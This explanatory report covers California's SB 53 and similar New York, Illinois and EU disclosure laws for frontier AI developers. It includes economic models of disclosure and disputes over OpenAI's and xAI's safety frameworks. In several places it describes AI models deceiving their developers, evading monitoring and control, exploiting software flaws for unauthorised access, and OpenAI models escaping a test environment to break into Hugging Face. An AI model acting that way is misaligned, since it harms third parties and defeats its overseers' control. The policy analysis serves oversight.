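# Effects of Mandatory Public Disclosure by Frontier AI Developers

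## What do the laws require frontier AI developers to publish?

Mandatory public disclosure laws require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to publish facts about those models and how they manage the dangers. California was the first American state to impose this duty, through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules under its AI Act. The American laws require developers to put certain information in writing and to publish most of it on a public website. They do not license models or set a level of safety that a model must reach.

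A developer cannot choose who reads a public website. Customers read it to learn what a model can do and on what conditions they may use it. Reporters, researchers, legislators and other members of the public look for signs that the developer is careful. Legislators presumably have these readers in mind, but rivals and attackers can read the same page. Economists call the loss a company suffers when rivals use information it has disclosed its proprietary cost. Rivals who can watch each other may also find it easier to keep prices high or terms alike without making an agreement, which is called tacit coordination. Attackers, who want to misuse or steal a model, are interested in its safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and other measures that make misuse or harmful behaviour less likely. A description of a safeguard may persuade a hospital to buy the model, but it may also show an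 attacker what to get around.

Legislators have two main ways to keep a fact from some of these readers. They can let developers redact sensitive passages before publishing a document, as all three state laws do. Or they can provide for confidential reporting, in which the developer informs only a government body or an outside reviewer bound to confidentiality.

### Who must publish under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines which developers it covers. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that the developer applies to an older model. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it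 and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The two thresholds are the computing used to build a model and the company's sales, so a company with a very large model but low sales has only the lighter duties. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but changing the thresholds requires a new statute.

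A developer must publish a report on a model when it deploys that model, which means making it available to someone outside the company to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer therefore does not have to publish a report on a model, however capable, that it keeps for its own staff.

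### The service details

Before or at the moment of deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. For developers below the revenue threshold the report needs only the service details, the basic facts of the offer. There are seven:

1. the developer's website;
2. a way for a person to communicate with the developer;
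3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the types of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

These seven requirements are light, and two of them are for contact details. The last is probably the most informative, since a developer's conditions of use set out what customers may not do with a model. But the words "generally applicable" seem to exclude any conditions that a developer negotiates with a single customer.

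SB 53's list of required service details does not include prices or the model's size, speed or scores on tests of ability. The omission of prices is a little odd, because price is among the first things a buyer would compare, and the statute's opening findings include the claim that greater transparency can advance competition, without an explanation of how. The most likely reason is that SB 53 is a safety law, and that legislators meant the service details as a minimum for companies too small to bear the law's other requirements.

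### The safety framework

The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers and concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares. Many common worries about AI, such as bias, privacy breaches and fraud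 against individuals, mostly fall outside the definition, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish anything about them.

For the risks inside the definition, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework (the Act's own term is "frontier AI framework"). This is its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and it has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects:

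1. building national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice into the framework;
2. defining the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards on the strength of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
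5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards;
6. revising the framework, including how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that govern how a model turns inputs into outputs, from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders;
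8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

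The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two and a half weeks before the governor signed the bill, notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers have only to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Under the Act, each developer picks its own thresholds and safeguards, but once it has published them in its framework, failing to comply with that framework is itself a violation. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less, because a framework with few definite commitments is hard to breach.

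*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's design. Because AI changes so fast, it argues, early rules may entrench the wrong policy and late ones may leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves risk management to the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind their practices so that government bodies can check it. On this view, later rules can draw on what the companies publish. Whether the publications are detailed enough to serve as evidence depends a good deal on how California implements the Act. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices still to be made.

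### The risk summaries and the penalties

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things to the transparency report for each model it deploys: the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results of those assessments, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. The Act does not require the developer to publish the assessments themselves. A developer that used no third-party evaluators can report this without violating the Act.

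Developers may publish all of this, including the service details, inside a larger document. They often use a system card, a report on one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A system card that contains the required items complies with SB 53.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own framework. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only California's attorney general can sue. The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can incur it.

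SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers are legally required to publish the seven service details, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also limits the civil penalty for publication failures to large frontier developers.

### What goes only to the state

Two kinds of information go to California's Office of Emergency Services and not onto the website.

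One is the report of a critical safety incident, which every frontier developer must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Legislature gave the term four meanings:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
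- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

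These definitions are narrow. *Trust but Verify* mentions models that have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A break-in like this that hurt nobody would seem to require a report only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or the model had deceived its developer in the way just described. Even reported incidents are not made public. From 1 January 2027, the Office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report that anonymises and aggregates them.

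The other confidential item is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which large frontier developers send to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The public can read in the framework how a developer assesses the models its own staff use, while the summary gives the state the findings. California's public records law does not cover either kind of report. The Legislature's stated reason, in the last section of the Act, is that the information might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

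### How the Legislature narrowed SB 53

The legislation did not always treat internal-use assessments as confidential. SB 53 followed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which would have put obligations on computing providers and auditors as well as developers and required a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended an approach built on transparency. SB 53 was intended to put that report into law, and it was narrowed further as it moved through the Legislature.

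The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the late amendments and said they were generally meant to address the concerns of opponents, who included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill. The revenue threshold for a large frontier developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Developers under the revenue threshold moved to the short transparency report. Some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm, and the attorney general lost a power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.

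Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026, this requirement was not in the original bill either; legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. Developers must still state how far third parties took part.

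The important amendment for who can read developers' disclosures is the one on internal use. The earlier version would have required developers to publish risk assessments of models they were using internally. The final version requires them to send only summaries to the state, in confidence. The committee's analysis gives no separate reason for this change, but rivals could have learned from published assessments what a company was about to launch, and attackers could have learned which unreleased weights were worth stealing. The change leaves the public unable to check how a company handles its most advanced systems before anyone outside the company can use them.

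### New York, Illinois, the European Union and AB 2013

The table compares the main duties. In the American rows, "frontier" and "large" refer to the two thresholds in SB 53, which New York and Illinois have copied. AB 2013 is a separate California law on training data.

| Law and duty | Reader | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: service details | Public | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
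| SB 53: safety framework, risk summaries | Public | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53: incident reports; internal-use summaries | State only | Frontier developers; large ones only for internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: service details | Public | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act: safety framework "in detail", risk summaries | Public | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
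| New York RAISE Act: incident reports; internal-use summaries | State only | Frontier developers; large ones only for internal use | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: service details, machine-readable risk summaries | Public | Frontier developers; large ones only for summaries | 1 January 2027, though accounts differ |
| Illinois SB 315: safety framework | Public | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
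| Illinois SB 315: audit summary and redacted audit report | Public | Large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028; publication within 30 days of receipt |
| Illinois SB 315: incident reports; internal-use summaries | State only | Frontier developers; large ones only for internal use | 1 January 2027, though accounts differ |
| EU AI Act: summary of training content | Public | Providers of general-purpose AI models, at any revenue | 2 August 2025 for new models |
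| EU Code of Practice: summarised safety framework and model reports | Public, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025, with the Act's duties |
| AB 2013: documentation of training data | Public | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians and released or substantially modified since 2022 | 1 January 2026 |

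Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The replacement matched the thresholds to California's, and the codified text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its ten framework subjects and seven service details are almost word for word the same as California's. One difference in wording may matter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. If New York's regulators enforce that wording, a company that publishes one framework for the whole country will presumably write it to meet New York's requirement.

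New York also shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every two years naming their owners and contacts, or face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The office in charge, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, may consider adding publication requirements by regulation, without another vote of the legislature. No California agency has this power under SB 53. The state has been preparing for the start date. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the filing portal is open and that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

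Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires the same service details, ten subjects and risk summaries, but the summaries must be machine-readable so that others can more easily verify claims about models. This should also make it easier for anyone, including rivals, to compare developers. A larger change is the compulsory yearly audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party, with no financial ties in either direction, and give it access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and copy nothing. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

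According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has a similar audit requirement. The law firm lists the Illinois penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as New York's. The bill passed by the Illinois Senate applies these penalties only to large frontier developers, for a missing audit as well as a missing publication.

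The Illinois transparency reports appear to be required from 1 January 2027, when Latham & Watkins says the Act as a whole takes effect. A summary in the National Law Review gives 1 January 2028 for both these and incident reports, but the enacted text applies that date only to the safety framework and the audit. The timing of the risk summaries is less clear, because they cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. This uncertainty should matter little in practice, since a large frontier developer will already have a framework and a transparency report on its website to comply with California's law. A single national standard could replace all three state laws if Congress passes one of the bills before it.

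CSIS concludes that the European Union's regime covers more models, more risks and a broader set of harms than any American state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that the state laws address. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its term for the most serious dangers, once training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. Fines for providers of such models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

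Yet a wider regime does not necessarily require developers to publish more. Most of the documentation that the AI Act requires goes to the Commission's AI Office or to businesses that build products on the model. Providers mainly have to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, covers safety frameworks. Publishing the framework is one of four obligations that CSIS found in all nine regimes it compared, but the Code's version is the weakest of those in force. Signatories publish only summaries, with sensitive material removed, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The full framework and the full report on each model go to the AI Office. The European regulator therefore sees more than California's, though the public may well see less.

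AB 2013 differs from the other American laws, and the EU rules resemble it most in what they require about training data. The legislative counsel's digest at the head of SB 53 describes AB 2013 as already in force. A developer must post documentation of the data used to train a generative AI system before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians, and the duty covers anything released since 1 January 2022. The digest's description includes no computing or revenue threshold, so a small company with a modest image generator has to publish even though SB 53 does not apply to it. The ten subjects of a safety framework concern how a company manages danger, whereas training data is used to make the product itself, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has gone to court to avoid disclosing it.

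## What have the mandates added to what developers published by choice?

Developers had published much of what SB 53 requires before the law existed. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), had reached its second version by April 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found twelve companies with a published framework at the end of that year. OpenAI alone issued at least four system cards in 2025. The effect of the mandates is therefore only the difference between what developers publish now and what they would have published anyway. According to a well-known argument in economics, this difference should be close to zero.

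### The unravelling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) each argued that a seller with good news has good reason to disclose it, so buyers should treat silence as bad news. Suppose the quality of a developer's model lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Each developer knows its own model's quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody discloses, buyers expect the average, 50, so every developer above 50 can raise its price by disclosing. Once they do, buyers know that the silent developers are below 50 and expect only 25 from them, so those between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing too. The cut-off halves each round until all but the very worst have disclosed. Economists call this unravelling. If it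 happened in practice, buyers would learn nothing from a disclosure law that they had not already worked out.

The argument assumes that sellers tell the truth, that buyers notice what is missing and know the seller has the information, and that publishing it costs nothing. All of these assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. If a system card gives no result for a test of dangerous knowledge, a buyer can't tell whether the result was alarming or the developer never ran the test. SB 53 helps with truthfulness by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it cannot make buyers notice what is missing.

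Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops the assumption that disclosure is free. In its model, a manager knows something about the firm's value, but revealing it carries a proprietary cost because rivals can use the information. Any such cost stops the unravelling partway. Investors can no longer tell a silent firm with bad news from one whose news is fairly good but not worth the cost of publishing, so they value both at the same average.

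In the example above, let disclosure cost c. A developer of quality q gets q − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of all silent developers, which is t/2 when every developer below some cut-off t is silent. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With a cost of 10, the cut-off starts at 60, because buyers at first pay silent developers 50, and then falls to 40, 30, 25 and so on towards 20.

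| Cost of disclosing | Developers who stay silent | Price buyers pay a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None but the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

In this model, a mandate adds most where disclosure costs most. It adds disclosures from the bottom fifth of developers when the cost is 10 and from the bottom three-fifths when the cost is 30. The service details required by SB 53 cost little to disclose. A company selling a model is unlikely to hide which languages it supports, so that requirement has probably added very little.

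Buyers may pay little for evidence that a developer has made a catastrophe less likely, because most of the victims would be people who never bought the model. If buyers pay only half a unit for each point of quality, the condition becomes t/2 − c = t/4 and the cut-off doubles to 4c. At a cost of 10, developers below 40 now stay silent. Voluntary disclosure should therefore cover catastrophic risk less fully than coding ability, even if the two cost the same to publish.

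The model also treats disclosure as all or nothing. Real developers can publish a document and still leave readers not much wiser.

### What developers published by choice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure, such as whether a company states how much computing it used in a model's final training run. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The researchers finalised the scores before October 2025, so the index covers the period before SB 53 took effect.

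The average score on the index was about 41 out of 100, far below the full disclosure that unravelling would produce. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing used in training, how people use their models and how those models affect the economy. Most companies publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

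Some of this fits Verrecchia's account. Rivals would most like to know about training data and computing. But a company that describes its training data may also invite copyright suits, such as the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the index cannot separate these motives. The ranking of companies is harder to explain by quality alone. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and do not develop the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a very high one. Perhaps business customers reward disclosure more than consumers do, or perhaps developers at the frontier have more for rivals to copy. Either would make the cut-off for disclosure lower for the top scorers than for the frontier developers.

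A company can stop publishing voluntarily whenever it likes, and a legal duty removes that option for the items it covers. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell back in 2025. Part of the fall may have come from a harder test, since the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added new companies. Still, Meta's score halved, Mistral's dropped by more than two-thirds and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Much of the earlier rise came from companies revealing new information, on 16.6 indicators on average, when the researchers requested reports in 2024, so many of those facts can't have been very difficult to disclose.

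However, SB 53 covers few of the items where the index found the largest gaps. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, computing, energy and labour. The Act requires developers to disclose almost nothing about these, so a developer could comply fully and still score badly on the index. AB 2013, the separate California law on training data, addresses some of the data questions.

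The evaluation by Stelling and colleagues is closer to SB 53's subject. The researchers, all then at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the twelve published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

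A standard borrowed from nuclear power may be too demanding for a young industry, so the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. So even without new science, the typical developer could have promised much more than it did. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best available practice scored 75%. Naming the executive who can stop a release reveals few secrets, yet most of the twelve companies scored zero for having a dedicated risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

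These scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it, and the scoring involves some judgement. They show fairly clearly how companies write when no law binds them to the text. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and several had weakened earlier commitments without giving a clear reason.

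### More pages in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best source on the first months under SB 53. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six areas, and seven outside experts graded each area from A to F.

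| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- |

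The overall grades cover much besides disclosure, including military use and harms to current users, so OpenAI's lower grade does not mean that it published less. The institute's finding on frameworks is more directly about disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but the institute judged that the new versions "have weak teeth".

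Stelling and colleagues give a sensible test of whether disclosure is useful: an outsider should be able to predict what the company will decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, and tell afterwards whether it did what it said. By that test, the additional pages seem to have added little. The Future of Life Institute found that the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Google DeepMind's newer framework covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, but it remains unclear who at the company can halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to deploy. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold.

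Even the extra pages cannot be attributed wholly to SB 53. Companies had promised frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and all five of these developers had one in some form before California's governor signed the bill. The European duties had applied since August 2025. A company updating its framework in early 2026 could have been responding to the California law, the European duties or its own staff's worries about much more capable models.

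There is also no good comparison group. The institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. The first three are Chinese and differ from the American developers in many ways besides the laws that bind them. Mistral is French, and the European Code of Practice calls for only a public summary, so what Mistral has published of its framework is a poor guide to what the rules have achieved.

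Anthropic's documents from before and after SB 53 can be compared more closely. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company already had a detailed voluntary plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked specific capabilities to specific safeguards and promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the Act. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with defined levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, which had been central to the voluntary policy. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on this issue, so this assessment of the compliance framework comes from a critic.

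If that account is right, readers now have two documents instead of one, and only the less detailed one is binding. But California could not enforce any of the older policy under SB 53 before 2026, so the law has still added some enforceable commitments, even if they are vague.

Stelling and colleagues found that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework sensibly or just weakened it. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish those reasons. This duty applies only to the framework the law requires, so a company that keeps its more demanding promises in a voluntary document can still loosen them without explaining itself to the state.

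### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a developer had broken its framework under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for writing software. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests and the company could not rule it out.

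Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating triggers safeguards, and the dispute is over which ones. A table in the framework lists the risks and required safeguards for each capability threshold. For High cybersecurity, it lists two risks. The first is that a model might help attackers carry out many more cyberattacks. The second is that, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get around OpenAI's own controls, such as monitoring or the isolated environments in which it runs, could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The required safeguards include protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or evading oversight. The table's entry for this safeguard includes no condition about autonomy.

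The Midas Project read the line literally. On 10 February, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported its allegation that OpenAI had broken a promise that SB 53 makes binding by releasing the model, which it had rated High, without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. The group added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release.

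OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It had already set out its defence in the system card, before the allegation appeared. In a note there, OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that any internally deployed model with a High cyber rating needs the safeguards. OpenAI had intended to require them only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

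Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. But the ambiguity predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from when the framework was new, said that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. It called the passages on autonomy confusing and suggested that the safeguards might depend on autonomy together with a High rating, which is close to what OpenAI later claimed to have meant. The author was not sympathetic to OpenAI and called it very untrustworthy on safety.

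The rest of the framework does not settle which reading is right. Under a second table, a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category may need a report on its misalignment safeguards. If every model rated High in cyber needed those safeguards anyway, this entry would be redundant for cyber, which supports OpenAI's reading. But the entry would still have an effect for models rated High in biology, for which the first table requires no misalignment safeguards, so the Midas Project's reading remains possible. OpenAI's reading is possible too, but most people who saw the word "require" with no condition attached would probably not read it that way.

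The defence is weaker on autonomy than on grammar. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The framework defines this autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a cyberattack. One of the two ways to reach the High cyber threshold is to automate cyber operations from start to finish. These definitions overlap a good deal, so it is a little awkward for OpenAI to be confident that the model lacks the second capability when it cannot rule out the first. According to the system card, the American government's testing centre also saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Finding software bugs for a long time is not the same as running an attack, so this does not prove autonomy in the framework's sense, but it is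 not reassuring. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but it checked that activity only after the fact and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The question came up again in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that models able to operate alone over a weekend plainly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could not use the same defence again. He and others also claimed that the models appeared to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Johnston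 conceded that this wording was also open to dispute. One route to the threshold involves finding previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this and promised a technical report.

The state has since acted on the July attack. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November Bonta sued, alleging that the company misled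 and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, both of which long predate SB 53 (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). As reported, the case centers on the Hugging Face attack, and the February allegation appears to remain unresolved.

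### Do binding promises reward vague ones?

SB 53 holds large frontier developers to their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to promise little, or to word promises so loosely that several kinds of conduct would satisfy them. Loose wording also makes a breach harder to prove.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is often cited for this argument but supports only part of it. OpenAI wrote the disputed table in April 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill, so the Act can't have caused the ambiguity. Stelling and colleagues also found vague language throughout the industry before any of it was binding in California. But the dispute does suggest that ambiguity protects a company once its commitments are binding. OpenAI relied on the ambiguity in its defence, and no penalty for the February release is publicly known. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a framework is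 legally unclear. Until a court decides how to read an ambiguous commitment, a developer has good reason to expect a generous reading. A court could instead hold the unclear wording against the company that wrote it, which would make vagueness a legal risk.

A precise promise is easier to check than a vague one. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with a numerical limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, above the limit. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but anyone could compare the two numbers. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult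 reasoning test where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1%. Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied, and later that it had done additional ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. Most people would call the increase in Deep Think's score material, but the framework contains no figure that settles it. The two episodes give companies a reason to avoid numerical limits.

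Anthropic's compliance framework is better evidence that the law affects how companies write, because Anthropic wrote it specifically for SB 53 and already had a more detailed document it could have used. Gallagher infers that the company was minimising its legal commitments. That seems likely, though a company might also want a separate document so that it can revise its research plans without a legal filing each time. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the voluntary policy, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, attributed its weakening to competition, and SB 53 did not require the company to keep or drop the promise.

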